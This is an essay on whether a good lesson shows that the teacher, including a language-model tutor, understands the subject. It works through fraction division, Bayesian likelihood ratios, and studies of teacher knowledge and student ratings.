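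Carter and Nickel have another example that comes closer. Rupert has lost his voice and his internet connection, so his eight-year-old son Ian phones the provider and repeats the instructions to his father. Ian doesn't understand them, but Rupert uses them to fix the connection. A teacher who reads out a script on 1¾ ÷ ½ is in Ian's position. The pupils may learn a lot, because whoever wrote the script understood fractions and guessed where pupils would get stuck. The teacher's ignorance will show only if someone asks a question that the script doesn't cover.

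Joseph Jacotot, an exiled French schoolteacher, taught without even a script. In 1818 his students spoke Flemish but no French, and he spoke no Flemish. According to the magazine The Point, he gave them a bilingual edition of Fénelon's *Télémaque* and asked them to learn the French text from the facing translation, going over it until they could recite it. They then wrote about the book in clear French. Jacotot concluded that learners need neither explanations nor a knowledgeable teacher. Rancière's *The Ignorant Schoolmaster* made the episode famous among philosophers of education.

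The episode supports Jacotot on explanations. It does not show that a teacher can be ignorant of the subject, because Jacotot knew French and lacked only a language in which to explain it. His later teaching of painting and the piano, at which he had little skill, fits that conclusion better. His students also had a good book, a translation by someone who knew both languages, and a teacher who kept them working. A teacher of fractions could similarly give a pupil 1¾ metres of ribbon and a half-metre stick, and insist that he keep measuring until he could say what to do with the leftover piece. If the pupil arrived at 3½, that would not be evidence that the teacher could have worked out the answer.

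### What the learner has to do

In *De Magistro* ("On the Teacher"), a dialogue with his son Adeodatus, Augustine of Hippo (354–430) went further than Jacotot and argued that nobody learns anything from words. *Augustine on the Varieties of Understanding* (Nawar, 2015) traces the argument. Adeodatus at first thinks that people can't learn without signs. If someone asks what walking is and you get up and walk, the person asking might think that walking means strolling, or going exactly that far. Augustine replies that a man who knows nothing about bird-catching can learn what it is by watching a bird-catcher at work, without being told anything.

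Words can't do the same, in Augustine's view, because a word only points to something else. A listener can't tell what the word points to unless he already knows the thing, and then the word just reminds him of it. A teacher's words can therefore prompt the pupil to look, but the pupil has to see for himself whether what the teacher says is true. Augustine thought people can do this because Christ teaches them from within.

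The classicist Myles Burnyeat took Augustine's argument to be about understanding. A pupil can know that certain lines prove a theorem because a teacher said so, but only the pupil can see how the lines fit together to prove it. Nawar objects that many of Augustine's examples, such as knowing what walking is, are too simple for this reading because they involve hardly any explanation to grasp. He thinks Augustine's complaint was that ideas formed from hearsay match the world only by luck, and that people who accept a claim on someone's word haven't thought through the reasons for it. On either reading, a pupil who writes 3½ because the teacher said so still has to work out the reasons for that answer.

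In *Words Without Knowledge* (2026), on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association, Rituparna Roy and Paula Oliveira e Silva use Augustine to argue that language models use signs without understanding them, because models lack the inner state in which knowledge consists. But Augustine's argument about learning concerns what words can do for a listener, whatever produced them. Roy and Oliveira e Silva therefore have to assume that models lack the inner state, since the argument doesn't establish it. Blaschko, in *De Magistro Automaticus*, points out that if the argument shows chatbots can't teach, it shows that people can't either. He concludes that an educator's job is to put students in a position to see for themselves, though he doubts that AI can do this.

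Philosophers disagree about whether one person can pass understanding to another by testimony, that is, by saying something that the other accepts. Linda Zagzebski says that knowledge can pass in this way but understanding can't, and that a good teacher can at most recreate the conditions that produce understanding and hope that the student gets it too. Hills explains this by saying that understanding involves abilities, which people seldom acquire just by listening, much as few people learn to swim from a textbook.

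Boyd (2017), in *Testifying Understanding*, replies that the claim seems true because philosophers choose difficult examples. He argues that a speaker can directly pass on understanding of things that are easy to understand, either for everyone or for a person with the right background. His example is a baseball pitcher who deliberately lets a strong batter go to first base because the next batter is weaker. An experienced fan who hears this reason will probably see the point at once, whereas a newcomer may have to piece it together.

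Grimm (2019), in *Transmitting Understanding and Know-How*, takes a similar view. When an announcement at Paddington Station said that a passenger's illness had delayed the train, he understood why it was late because he already knew how an illness might hold up a train. Grimm compares testimony to giving someone a corkscrew, either whole or as a box of parts. Those who deny that testimony can transmit understanding tend to think that knowledge arrives whole and understanding arrives in parts. Grimm thinks that both arrive in parts. For example, someone who doesn't know the terms gains no knowledge from hearing that "phonemes can take variant allophones", however reliable the speaker.

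Greco (2018), in *Education and the Transmission of Understanding*, also thinks that a course of lectures can transmit understanding, but adds that the best teaching shows students how to produce knowledge for themselves.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Zagzebski allows that teachers can help bring about understanding, and Grimm insists that the recipient always has work to do. They differ mainly over how much work the recipient can do before "transmit" becomes the wrong word. So part of any student's success is due to the student. Suppose a teacher tells two pupils, "Think how many halves there are in a whole." One already thinks of division as fitting pieces into a length, and gets 3½ straight away. The other thinks of division only as sharing things among people, can't imagine sharing ribbon among half a person, and stays stuck. The teacher said the same thing to both,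 so the difference in their results can't come from the teacher's understanding.

### A ladder of teaching acts

An examiner can also look at what the teacher does, regardless of what the pupil learns from it. The following acts are ordered roughly from least to most demanding for a teacher who has no ready-made text to draw on.

1. Reciting the rule. The teacher says, "Turn the second fraction upside down and multiply." This takes only memory, and Ian could do it over the phone.
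2. Rephrasing the rule. The teacher says, "Swap the top and bottom of the fraction you're dividing by, then multiply the two fractions together." This takes a command of language, as when the daughter in Sullivan's story told her friend about the batteries, but no grasp of why the rule works.
3. Inventing a story problem that fits. The teacher asks how many half-cups there are in 1¾ cups of flour. Three half-cups use up 1½ cups, and the remaining quarter-cup is half of another, which makes 3½. The teacher has to know what dividing by a half means, because a story that sounds much the same can be wrong. Sharing 1¾ cups equally between two bowls gives 7/8 of a cup each, which is the answer to 1¾ ÷ 2.
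4. Answering an unexpected question. A pupil has noticed that people multiply fractions by multiplying the tops and multiplying the bottoms. He asks whether he can divide 7/4 by 1/2 in the same way, with 7 ÷ 1 = 7 on top and 4 ÷ 2 = 2 underneath. That gives 7/2, or 3½. A teacher who has only the rule may call this a lucky accident. In fact it always works, because division undoes multiplication, and multiplying 7/2 by 1/2 leads straight back to 7/4. It just gets messy when the numbers don't divide evenly.
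5. Explaining a pupil's mistake. A pupil gets 7/8 because he divided by 2, perhaps having heard "divide by a half" as "divide in half". The teacher has to work backwards from the wrong answer to the thought behind it, while keeping the right way of thinking in view. The answer alone may not be enough. A pupil who forgot to turn the ½ over would have multiplied 7/4 by 1/2 and also got 7/8, so the teacher may need to ask how he did it.

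Stella could probably do the equivalent of all five acts when teaching evolution. Jacotot did none of them when his students were learning French, and they learned it anyway, so a pupil's success can't show what level of understanding the teacher has reached.

The order holds only when the task is new to the teacher. Half-cups of flour are a stock example, and anyone with a list of common wrong answers and their causes could look up 7/8 without thinking about division, much as the meerkats respond to the sound of a call. For that teacher, explaining 7/8 demands less than inventing a story in which 3½ is a speed, such as one about someone who walks 1¾ kilometres in half an hour. A rarer wrong answer, such as 2¾ from a pupil who doubled the 1 but not the ¾, would be harder to look up.

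## The argument from teaching to understanding

Suppose a language model has taught a pupil why 1¾ ÷ ½ is 3½, and the lesson went well. The case for saying that the model understands the sum has four steps:

1. The model taught the solution well.
2. A model that understands the solution is much more likely to teach it well than a model that doesn't.
3. No other explanation accounts for the lesson as well.
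4. So the model probably understands the solution.

This is an inference to the best explanation, so the first three claims could all be true and the last one false. Teachers reason about pupils in the same way. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) describes a tutor who concludes from a student's good marks that the student has grasped arithmetic, then learns that the student does no better than chance on other instructors' tests. Perhaps the student cheated, or memorised the answers to questions the tutor kept reusing. Understanding is then no longer the best explanation of the good marks.

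### What counts as teaching well

A critic can object in two ways to the claim that the model taught well. If teaching "well" includes understanding, the argument is circular. If it only means that the pupil's score went up, the teacher's understanding may not make that result much more likely, as Jacotot's students showed.

The solution is to choose evidence that an observer can check and that the model couldn't easily produce from memory. Suppose a pupil is asked how many half-metre pieces can be cut from 1¾ metres and answers 2¾, having doubled the 1 but not the ¾. A good teacher would identify this mistake and address it, for instance by asking how many half-metre pieces he could cut from the ¾ metre alone. He could cut one and a half, which makes 3½ in total. Anyone with a transcript can check whether the model replied like this, whatever they think about machine understanding. They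 should also check that the reply didn't come from an answer key or a person steering the lesson.

### Bayes' rule and a worked example

How much should a good lesson change someone's mind? Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the answer in terms of odds. Let U be the claim that the model understands, and E the result of a test. Then

P(U | E) / P(not U | E) = P(U) / P(not U) × P(E | U) / P(E | not U),

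where the upright bar means "given". The odds after the test are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Odds of 4 to 1 are a probability of 4/5, or 80%.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* illustrates likelihoods with a blood test for HIV that is positive for 99% of infected people and 5% of uninfected people. A positive result therefore multiplies the odds of infection by 0.99/0.05, or about 20.

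Nobody has comparable figures for language models teaching fractions, so the ones below are invented to show how the reasoning works. They start from even odds, and each row builds on the results above it, except that the last two rows are alternatives to each other.

| Result | Probability if the model understands | Probability if it doesn't | Likelihood ratio | Chance that it understands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
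| None yet | | | | 50% |
| It gives the right answer, 3½ | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.58 | 61% |
| It gives a polished explanation | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.19 | 65% |
| It handles the unforeseen 2¾ | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 | 88% |
| Or it fails to handle the 2¾ | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 32% |

In a hypothetical group of 200 models, 100 understand. Of those 100, 95 get the sum right, as do 60 of the others, so 95 of the 155 models with the right answer, or 61%, understand. About 90 of the models that understand and 48 of the others remain after the explanation. After the pupil's mistake, about 72 and 10 remain, so 72 of the 82 remaining models, or 88%, understand.

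The right answer raises the odds of understanding only a little, because a model can get it by "invert and multiply" without knowing why the rule works. The explanation raises them even less, because a model that has already produced 3½ from stored text probably has a stored explanation too. Most of the increase comes from how the model handles the pupil's odd mistake, and it depends on the assumption that a model without understanding would usually handle it badly. If the mistake were common enough for the model to have seen many replies to it, or if a developer had trained the model on the test, the 0.20 chance of handling it well without understanding would have to be higher.

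The even starting odds are also an assumption. Doctors consider how common a disease is before they interpret a test result, but nobody knows what proportion of language models understand fractions. The three successes together multiply the odds by about 7.5, so someone who began at 10% would end at 46% and still think it slightly more likely that the model doesn't understand. Someone who began at even odds would conclude that it probably does, even if the two agreed about every part of the lesson.

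### Results that come together

The probabilities in the table are conditional on earlier results because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia entry notes, separate likelihoods can be multiplied only when the results are independent given the hypothesis. Two tosses of a coin with a known bias are independent in this way, but a memorised answer and a memorised explanation are not, because one web page can supply both.

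Of the 100 models that don't understand, 60 get the sum right, and 48 of those 60 also give a good explanation, which is the 0.80 in the table. If only 2 of the 40 that get it wrong could give a good explanation, the total would be 50 of the 100. An examiner who asked how often models without understanding give good explanations would find a rate of 0.50, and might use that instead of 0.80. The likelihood ratio would then be 1.9 instead of 1.19, and the examiner would arrive at a probability of 75% instead of 65%.

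The extra ten points come from counting the same stored page twice. A long lesson can multiply this error. A model that has one stock explanation of the sum very probably has others. If it uses ribbons, then pizzas, then measuring cups, the second and third explanations add almost no evidence, though an examiner may feel that the model has passed three tests. A pupil's mistake adds more evidence when it leads the lesson to something the stock explanations don't cover.

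### Figures learned from people

Most of us get our sense of these probabilities from dealing with people. Someone who can't see why "invert and multiply" works rarely knows a good explanation of it by heart, let alone thousands to choose from. For a person without understanding, the probability of a polished explanation after a right answer might be 0.10, where the table has 0.80 for a model. The same explanation, word for word, would then take a person from 61% to 94% and a model from 61% to 65%. (Some researchers have turned this difference between people and models into a formal definition.)

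This is a serious objection to the claim that understanding makes good teaching much likelier, because it can leave the claim true of people and false of models. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, raise it against human tests in general. They compare giving such tests to language models with strapping a heart rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but if it showed zero nobody would conclude that the robot was dead. Before comparing scores across two groups, they argue, researchers have to establish measurement invariance:

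F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y).

Here X is the test score, ξ is the trait that the test should measure, g is the group, and F is the distribution of scores. The equation holds if members of group g who have the trait to degree y get the same spread of scores as everyone else who has it to that degree. For the equation to hold for explanations, a person and a model that both lack understanding would have to be equally likely to give a polished one, and they almost certainly aren't. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) similarly argues that a psychological scale doesn't remain valid for models just because a model can produce plausible answers.

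Human standards can also lead us to underestimate a model. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, warn against assuming that a model lacks real competence because its method differs from ours. On their view, a network with a general method of addition could be competent even if no human adds that way. Similarly, a model might explain 1¾ ÷ ½ as the slope of a line that rises 1¾ over a distance of ½. Few teachers would start there, but it's a good account of the division.

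The best reply is to measure the figures on machines instead of borrowing them. Sühr and colleagues recall that researchers used to judge saliency maps, pictures that are supposed to highlight what an image-recognition network relied on, partly by whether they looked sensible. Then someone made the maps for networks with random weights and got similar-looking pictures. An examiner can run the same kind of check on lessons with a program that just prints the nearest reply from a library of tutoring transcripts. Such a program doesn't understand fractions on most accounts. If it handles the 2¾ half the time, the 0.20 in the table is far too low for programs of that kind, and perhaps for language models too.

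The 0.80 is harder to measure because there is no agreed example of a language model that understands fractions, whereas a laboratory can try its HIV test on blood it knows is infected. The size of the ratio is therefore uncertain, but some tests are still stronger than others. An examiner can choose mistakes that the transcript library can't handle, and so put the claim of understanding in "grave danger", a phrase Sühr and colleagues quote from the psychologist Paul Meehl.

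### Other explanations of the lesson

Some explanations offered as alternatives to understanding are compatible with it. A common one is that a model is "just predicting the next token". Grzankowski and colleagues point out that an explanation undermines a claim about a mind only if the two compete and the explanation is better. Most people accept that someone's brain cells and their knowledge of arithmetic both explain how they divide fractions. Similarly, a model might predict the token after "1¾ ÷ ½ =" by doing arithmetic.

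The explanation that the model is adapting a stored lesson competes with the explanation that it understands the sum. The first has an advantage, because everyone agrees that models train on stored lessons. But it has to explain more than past successes. A sceptic who says after every good reply that something like it must have been in the training data can account for any lesson, and so can't predict which lessons will go badly. Grzankowski and colleagues make a similar complaint about explanations that appeal only to next-token prediction.

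A more useful sceptic would predict that the teaching will get worse when the wording changes. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends a similar check for psychological tests. Researchers write several versions of an item with the same meaning but different wording, and a consistent difference in performance between them suggests that the model is retrieving training text. An examiner could put the pupil's 2¾ into separate lessons about ribbon, jugs of water and a walker's speed. If the model teaches well only in the ribbon lesson, it has probably learned just that lesson.

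If the model teaches well with all three, the sceptic can suggest that it learned a more general pattern of lessons that also covers water and walking. At some point, such a pattern becomes hard to distinguish from a grasp of division. Grzankowski and colleagues admit that it is unclear how much novelty a test needs, and add that people also rely heavily on what they have encountered before.

There may also be rival explanations that nobody has thought of. The newer text of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry shows that a probability calculated from a list of known alternatives is only an upper limit, since adding a forgotten alternative can lower it but never raise it. Suppose that besides the 200 models there are 25 of a kind that the examiner overlooked. They have learned from tutoring records how to respond to wrong answers, without grasping division, and they pass all three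 tests as often as the models that understand. About 18 of them would pass, alongside the 72 that understand and the 10 that don't, and the probability that a passing model understands would drop from 88% to 72%. So the claim that no other explanation is as good covers only the explanations that someone has considered. This is true of scientific theories too, and people still rightly believe some of them. But language models are much newer, and we know far less about how they can go wrong.

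### When a model that understands teaches badly

Following the linguist Noam Chomsky, cognitive scientists distinguish competence from performance. Millière and Rathkopf define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets some standard of success, and competence as its capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Either can occur without the other, as when a student passes a test by cheating or a competent student fails because of nerves. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers apply the distinction to language models mostly in one direction, to explain away successes.

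They describe three things that can hide a model's competence. One is a demand unrelated to the ability being tested. To test whether models were sensitive to grammar, researchers asked them which sentence was better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". The models often did better when the researchers skipped the question and compared the probabilities the models gave the two sentences. Teaching makes many such demands. A model may have to use simple words and withhold the answer, and it can fail at either even if it understands the sum.

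Another is a limit on computation. Models often get a problem wrong when they have to answer at once but solve it when they can write out intermediate steps. A tutor that has to reply in one short sentence might miss the reasoning that led to the 2¾, but find it if it could first work through the possibilities in private.

The third is interference. Researchers trained a small network on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. The network developed a general method, but answers it had memorised earlier kept its test scores down until further training removed them. Grzankowski and colleagues report something that looks similar in full-sized models. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash and a surgeon refuses to operate on his son, saying "that boy is my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models kept giving this answer even when the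 riddle was changed so that the mother died. They may have been able to solve the new version, but the familiar wording triggered the standard answer. In the same way, a model could give a pupil a stock lesson on fractions even if it were capable of a better reply.

Passing and failing a test can differ greatly as evidence, and on an easy test a failure is the stronger evidence. If models that understand pass with probability p, and the others with probability q, a pass multiplies the odds that a model understands by p/q and a failure multiplies them by (1 − p)/(1 − q). For the sum itself, p is 0.95 and q is 0.60. A right answer multiplies the odds by only 1.58, while a wrong one divides them by 8, which would lower an examiner's probability that the model understands from 50% to 11%.

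Suppose strict instructions make the lesson so awkward that models that understand handle the 2¾ only 40% of the time, and models that don't understand do so 10% of the time. A pass still multiplies the odds of understanding by 4, which raises the examiner's probability from 65% to 88%. But a failure now multiplies the odds by 0.60/0.90, or two-thirds, which lowers the probability only to 56%, compared with 32% in the table. A hard lesson can therefore give good evidence that a model understands but only weak evidence that it doesn't.

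This could become an excuse for every failure. To prevent that, a tester can remove the suspected obstacle and try again, with looser instructions or more room to work. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) note that people in experiments often get instructions and practice trials, while models get neither. In one study of difficult nested sentences, models had seemed worse than people, but they did as well or better once the researcher put a few examples in the prompt. If a model still can't handle the 2¾ after such help, its failure is much stronger evidence that it doesn't understand.

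### Three conclusions of different strength

People can mean different things when they say that a good lesson shows understanding. The weakest claim is that the model is doing more than matching answers in this case. A fitting reply to an unforeseen mistake supports this fairly directly, because having the correct answer of 3½ stored doesn't help anyone work out how a student got 2¾. But the model might not manage such a reply again, just as a beginner who happens to produce a vase might not manage a second one.

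A bolder conclusion is that the model will do well on related problems. Queloz and Beckmann say that when we judge that a student has understood a principle, we are implicitly predicting that she could solve many other problems with it. This conclusion is the easiest to study because such predictions can be proved wrong. Researchers could have many models teach the same lesson, then give them new problems and see whether the models that taught better also solved more of them. The results would replace the invented 0.80 and 0.20 with real figures, though these would measure success on related problems rather than understanding.

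The choice of problems matters, because the rule alone is enough to work out that 1¾ ÷ ⅝ is 2⅘. Asking what the ⅘ is four-fifths of reveals more. The answer is a ⅝-metre piece, and four-fifths of that is the half metre of ribbon left over. An examiner can set such problems directly, but pupils in a lesson go wrong in ways that an examiner wouldn't think of, so it makes sense to use both.

The strongest conclusion is that the model understands in the full sense, and the evidence needed for it depends on the account of understanding. On a model-based account, researchers have to examine the inside of the language model. Van Duijn and colleagues illustrate this with a story about a boy called Maxi. While he is out, someone moves his chocolate from a blue cupboard to a green one. Researchers can ask a model where Maxi will look. They can also try to read from its internal activity where Maxi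 thinks the chocolate is. Better still, they can change that internal record from blue to green and see whether the model's answer changes with it. For the sum, they would look for whatever in the model records that a whole contains two halves, alter it, and see whether the answer and the explanation changed together. Van Duijn and colleagues say this kind of evidence is the strongest but still scarce, partly because it requires access to a model's weights.

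Grzankowski and colleagues think it can be reasonable to credit language models with knowledge and beliefs in an undemanding sense, such as having internal states with the right content and effects. They advise much more caution about conscious experience. Bayes' rule shows why a lesson gives little evidence of understanding in a demanding sense that requires experience. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely a good reply to the 2¾ is from a model that has experience than from one with the same abilities and no experience. If it's no more likely, the ratio is 1, and the odds that the model understands don't change, however well the lesson goes.

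## What research on human teachers and students shows

Nobody knows how often a language model that doesn't understand division by fractions can still teach it. Researchers do have figures for people, some of them on the problem 1¾ ÷ ½. Liping Ma, who studies mathematics education, gave this problem to schoolteachers in the United States and China for a book published in 1999. The teachers worked out the answer, then imagined teaching the topic and had to come up with "a good story or model" for it. Askey reprints the task in *Knowing and Teaching Elementary Mathematics*, an article with the same title as Ma's book.

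A reader of the book gives the main results in a forum post, *Question about elementary mathematics and teaching*. About 40% of the 23 American teachers calculated correctly, and one gave a correct story. All 72 teachers Ma interviewed in China calculated correctly, and 90% of them gave a correct story.

About nine of the Americans got 3½, and at least eight of them couldn't come up with a situation that the calculation describes. Among the Chinese teachers who got the right answer, only about one in ten couldn't. Someone who knew only that a teacher had written 3½ should have doubted that an American in the study could explain it, but been fairly confident that a Chinese teacher could. Sühr and colleagues raised this problem about comparing people with models, and here it arises between two groups of people.

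The most common mistake among the American teachers was to write a story about dividing by 2, such as sharing 1¾ pies between two people. The mistake is easy to miss because 1¾ pies make seven quarter-pies, so each person gets 3½ of them. The number matches the correct answer, but 3½ quarter-pies are only 7/8 of a pie. An examiner who only checked that the story ended in 3½ would mark it correct.

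Ma's groups were small, and she didn't choose them at random. Teachers may fail to think of a story because they lack practice at inventing them, or succeed because they remember one from a textbook. Still, the task showed differences between teachers that the calculation alone did not, which is the purpose of a teaching test.

In a study of German teachers, Baumert, Kunter and colleagues describe a contrasting case from earlier research. A teacher called Ms. Daniels had a reasonable conceptual understanding of dividing fractions but couldn't give her class a correct representation of the problem. This might show that she didn't fully understand it on Hills's demanding account, though on most others she understood it and taught it badly.

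### Whether pupils learn more from teachers who know more

Ma studied teachers without pupils present. In *Effects of Teachers' Mathematical Knowledge for Teaching on Student Achievement*, Hill, Rowan and Ball (2005) tested about 700 first- and third-grade teachers in 115 American schools and followed nearly 3,000 of their pupils for a year. The teachers' test had 30 multiple-choice questions, 14 on mathematics that many adults know and 16 on mathematics that mainly teachers need. In one of those 16, teachers saw three unusual ways of multiplying 35 by 25 and had to judge whether each would work for any two whole numbers. Others covered explanations of common rules, such as why a number is divisible by 4 whenever the number formed by its last two digits is.

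These questions come close to testing understanding-why, although the teachers only had to pick an answer. The researchers interviewed some teachers about their choices on a set of trial questions. Sound mathematical thinking had led to a wrong answer, or faulty thinking to a right one, in only 6.5% of cases. So for these teachers, a right answer to a well-designed question was good evidence of sound thinking.

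Pupils gained about 2¼ more points over the year for each standard deviation of teacher knowledge, which is roughly the gap between an average teacher and one who outscores five teachers in six. The average gain was 58 points in first grade and 39 in third, so the difference equals half or two-thirds of a month of extra progress. The effect is modest, but teacher knowledge predicted gains better than any other teacher characteristic in the study, including experience, certification and the time spent on mathematics each day.

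In first grade, nearly all of the difference in pupils' gains came from the teachers who knew least. Pupils whose teachers ranked in the bottom fifth for knowledge gained almost 10 points fewer than pupils whose teachers ranked in the top tenth, and above the bottom fifth more knowledge made no clear difference. The pattern was weaker in third grade. It seems that first-grade mathematics teachers need a certain level of knowledge, and that pupils' results are of little use for telling how far above that level a teacher is.

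To judge a teacher by the pupils, an examiner has to reason from gains back to knowledge. In first grade, differences between pupils in the same class made up about 85% of the variation in gains, and differences between teachers in the same school about 8%. Suppose, generously, that teachers differed in nothing except knowledge. The correlation between a teacher's knowledge and one pupil's gain could then be at most

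√(8 / (8 + 85)) ≈ 0.29,

where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. In the average of a class of 25, the pupils' differences partly cancel out, and the limit rises to

√(8 / (8 + 85/25)) ≈ 0.84.

The real correlations must be lower, because teachers also differ in patience, organization and other traits. But the calculation shows why one pupil learning to divide fractions is weak evidence about the teacher, and why a whole class is better evidence.

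Watching a lesson may give still better evidence of what the teacher understands. In *Mathematical knowledge for teaching and the mathematical quality of instruction* (2009), Hill, Blunk and colleagues used five case studies and statistics to examine how teachers' knowledge relates to the mathematical quality of their lessons. They found a strong association, along with several factors that helped or hindered teachers in using their knowledge.

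### Knowing the subject and knowing how to teach it

In 1986 the educational psychologist Lee Shulman distinguished several kinds of teachers' knowledge. Content knowledge is knowledge of the subject, including why its facts are true. For division by a half, it includes knowing that every whole contains two halves. Pedagogical content knowledge is knowledge of the subject for teaching, including good ways to represent an idea and what makes it easy or hard to learn. A teacher with this knowledge knows that pupils hear "divide by a half" as "divide in half", and that an example with a ribbon will help them more than one with a cake shared among friends.

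In *Teachers' Mathematical Knowledge, Cognitive Activation in the Classroom, and Student Progress*, Baumert, Kunter and colleagues (2010) measured teachers' content knowledge and pedagogical content knowledge separately in a representative sample of German tenth-grade classes and their teachers. To test content knowledge, they asked, for example, whether 0.999… equals 1, and why. To test pedagogical content knowledge, they asked teachers for as many ways as possible to explain to a puzzled student why (–1) × (–1) = 1. They also asked for a sketch of a parallelogram whose area students might fail to find with the usual formula. A good answer is a parallelogram that leans so far that its height falls outside the figure.

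Pedagogical content knowledge predicted students' progress better than content knowledge did. When Baumert and colleagues controlled for school type, a difference of one standard deviation in pedagogical content knowledge went with a difference of 0.42 standard deviations in class achievement, compared with 0.30 for content knowledge. These figures come from separate analyses, each with one kind of knowledge, and teachers who had one kind tended to have the other. In terms of students' scores, two similar classes whose teachers were two standard deviations apart in pedagogical content knowledge would finish the year between 0.33 and 0.46 standard deviations apart. This is a large difference, since the average student progressed by 0.35 standard deviations in the whole year.

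Teachers' content knowledge was related only to whether they chose material that fitted the curriculum. It had practically no relation to how much thinking their tasks demanded or how well they supported individual students. So a teacher who knows the mathematics may still teach it badly, as Ms. Daniels apparently did. But Baumert and colleagues hold that nobody can have much pedagogical content knowledge without substantial content knowledge. If they are right, a person who teaches mathematics well very probably knows it.

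Their study doesn't test that claim directly, but a study of science teachers comes close. In *Understanding Misconceptions*, Sadler and Sonnert (2016) describe research they published with colleagues in 2013 on 181 American middle school physical science teachers and 9,556 of their students. Teachers and students answered the same 20 multiple-choice questions, and the teachers also predicted the wrong answer students would choose most often for each question.

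On 12 of the questions, at least half of the students who answered incorrectly chose the same wrong answer, which suggests a shared misconception. One question was what happens to the wax of a candle that burns away completely. Only 17% of students chose the right answer, that it turns into invisible gases, and 59% thought it had all melted and dripped to the bottom of the holder. The table gives students' gains over the year, in standard deviations of their starting scores.

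| Type of question | What the teacher knew | Share of teachers' responses | Students' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No strong misconception | Not the right answer | 15.5% | 0.31 |
| No strong misconception | The right answer | 84.5% | 0.77 |
| Strong misconception | Not the right answer | 17.5% | 0.37 |
| Strong misconception | The right answer only | 41.8% | 0.40 |
| Strong misconception | The right answer and the commonest wrong one | 40.7% | 0.56 |

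Where students had no strong misconception, the teacher only needed to know the science. Where they did, a teacher who knew only the science was hardly more effective than one who got the question wrong. The benefit was also specific to the topic, so knowing electrical circuits well did little for a teacher's lessons on chemical reactions. Students who did badly on a few reading and arithmetic questions in the same test made no significant gain on the misconception questions, whatever their teacher knew. Sadler and Sonnert caution that the teachers were volunteers.

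The study's data also give a human version of the likelihood ratio for handling a pupil's unexpected mistake, which the worked example assumed was 4. Teachers who knew the right answer to a misconception question also predicted the most common wrong answer 49% of the time (40.7% of all responses out of 82.5%). Teachers who didn't know the right answer predicted the most common wrong one 11% of the time (2.0% out of 17.5%). The ratio is about 4.3. A teacher who could name the misconception therefore had a 95% chance of knowing the science, compared with 82.5% for teachers in general and 73% for those who couldn't name it.

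This ratio probably makes the test look better than it is. Most teachers who got a question wrong had chosen the students' misconception as their own answer, so they could hardly name it as the most likely mistake. Teachers can also know the right answer without understanding why it is right. The 2.0% comes from people, so the rate for language models could be much higher.

### When advice and lectures mislead

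Levari, Gilbert and Wilson (2022), in *Tips From the Top*, tested whether people should ask the best performers for advice, as they usually do, in a series of studies with 8,693 participants. In one study, 100 people played six rounds of Word Scramble, a game of finding words in a letter grid, and wrote advice for later players. The researchers then gave some of 2,085 new players advice from a randomly chosen adviser and gave the others none. The Association for Psychological Science's *Experts Don't Always Give Better Advice* reports that advice helped, but that the best players' advice helped no more than anyone else's. A similar study with darts had much the same results.

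If advisers' own scores don't predict how much their advice helps, then helpful advice isn't evidence that the adviser scores highly. But finding words quickly is a skill that may not involve any reasons a person could grasp, so the result applies only loosely to explaining a sum. The advisers also wrote their tips without seeing anyone play, so they couldn't respond to players' mistakes. Young (2022), in *Top performers don't always provide the best advice*, adds that the study measured only short-term improvement, and that players with more time might have benefited more from the longer advice.

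The players' opinions of the advice are more worrying for an examiner. They rated the best performers' tips as more helpful, although they knew nothing about who had written them. Two assistants coded the advice for seven features, including how articulate and how authoritative it was. Only the number of suggestions consistently predicted how helpful people found the advice, and it had no correlation with how much the advice actually helped. (AI judges can make similar mistakes about style.)

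The best players may have left out things that had become automatic for them. Education researchers call a related problem the expert blind spot. Nathan and Petrosino (2003), in *Expert Blind Spot Among Preservice Teachers*, found that trainee teachers who knew more advanced mathematics were more likely to think that pupils must master equations before they can solve word problems. Earlier research had found that beginners in algebra often did better on the word problems. An expert can therefore understand a subject and still misjudge what learners find difficult.

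Lecturers can also impress an audience without knowing the subject. For *The Doctor Fox Lecture* (1973), Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly hired an actor to play Dr Myron L. Fox, an authority on the application of mathematics to human behaviour. They coached the actor, who knew nothing about the topic, to lecture on game theory in medical education using double talk, invented words, contradictions and jokes. Three audiences totalling 55 people, mostly educators and mental health professionals, saw the lecture live or on video. Most of their ratings were favourable.

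The study shows that an evaluation form can fail to detect a lecturer's complete lack of knowledge. It can't show that style matters more than content, because there was no proper lecture for comparison and nobody measured what the audience had learned. Fox also took questions, and his answers didn't reveal his ignorance to the audience. Turing's viva depends on an interrogator who can tell a good reply from a bad one, and Fox's listeners were not experts in game theory. A pupil who is just learning to divide fractions also lacks the expertise to judge a teacher's answers, which is a reason not to let the pupil decide whether the teacher understood.

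Universities often treat students' ratings of their lecturers as a measure of teaching. The best evidence on whether ratings reflect learning comes from large courses in which several lecturers teach separate groups that then sit the same exam. An influential analysis of such studies found a correlation of about 0.4 between a group's ratings and its exam results. Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, reanalyzed the data and found that this correlation came largely from small studies with unusually high figures. Once they allowed for this, the correlation was close to zero, which suggests that finding out whether a lesson worked requires testing what the students can do.

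### Explaining as an examination

Explaining can show people that they understand less than they thought. In *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002), Rozenblit and Keil asked people to rate how well they understood things like zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. After writing out, step by step, how some of them worked, the participants rated their understanding lower. Ratings fell much less, or not at all, when people had to recall facts, retell the plot of a film or describe a procedure. Rozenblit and Keil call the overconfidence about how things work the illusion of explanatory depth.

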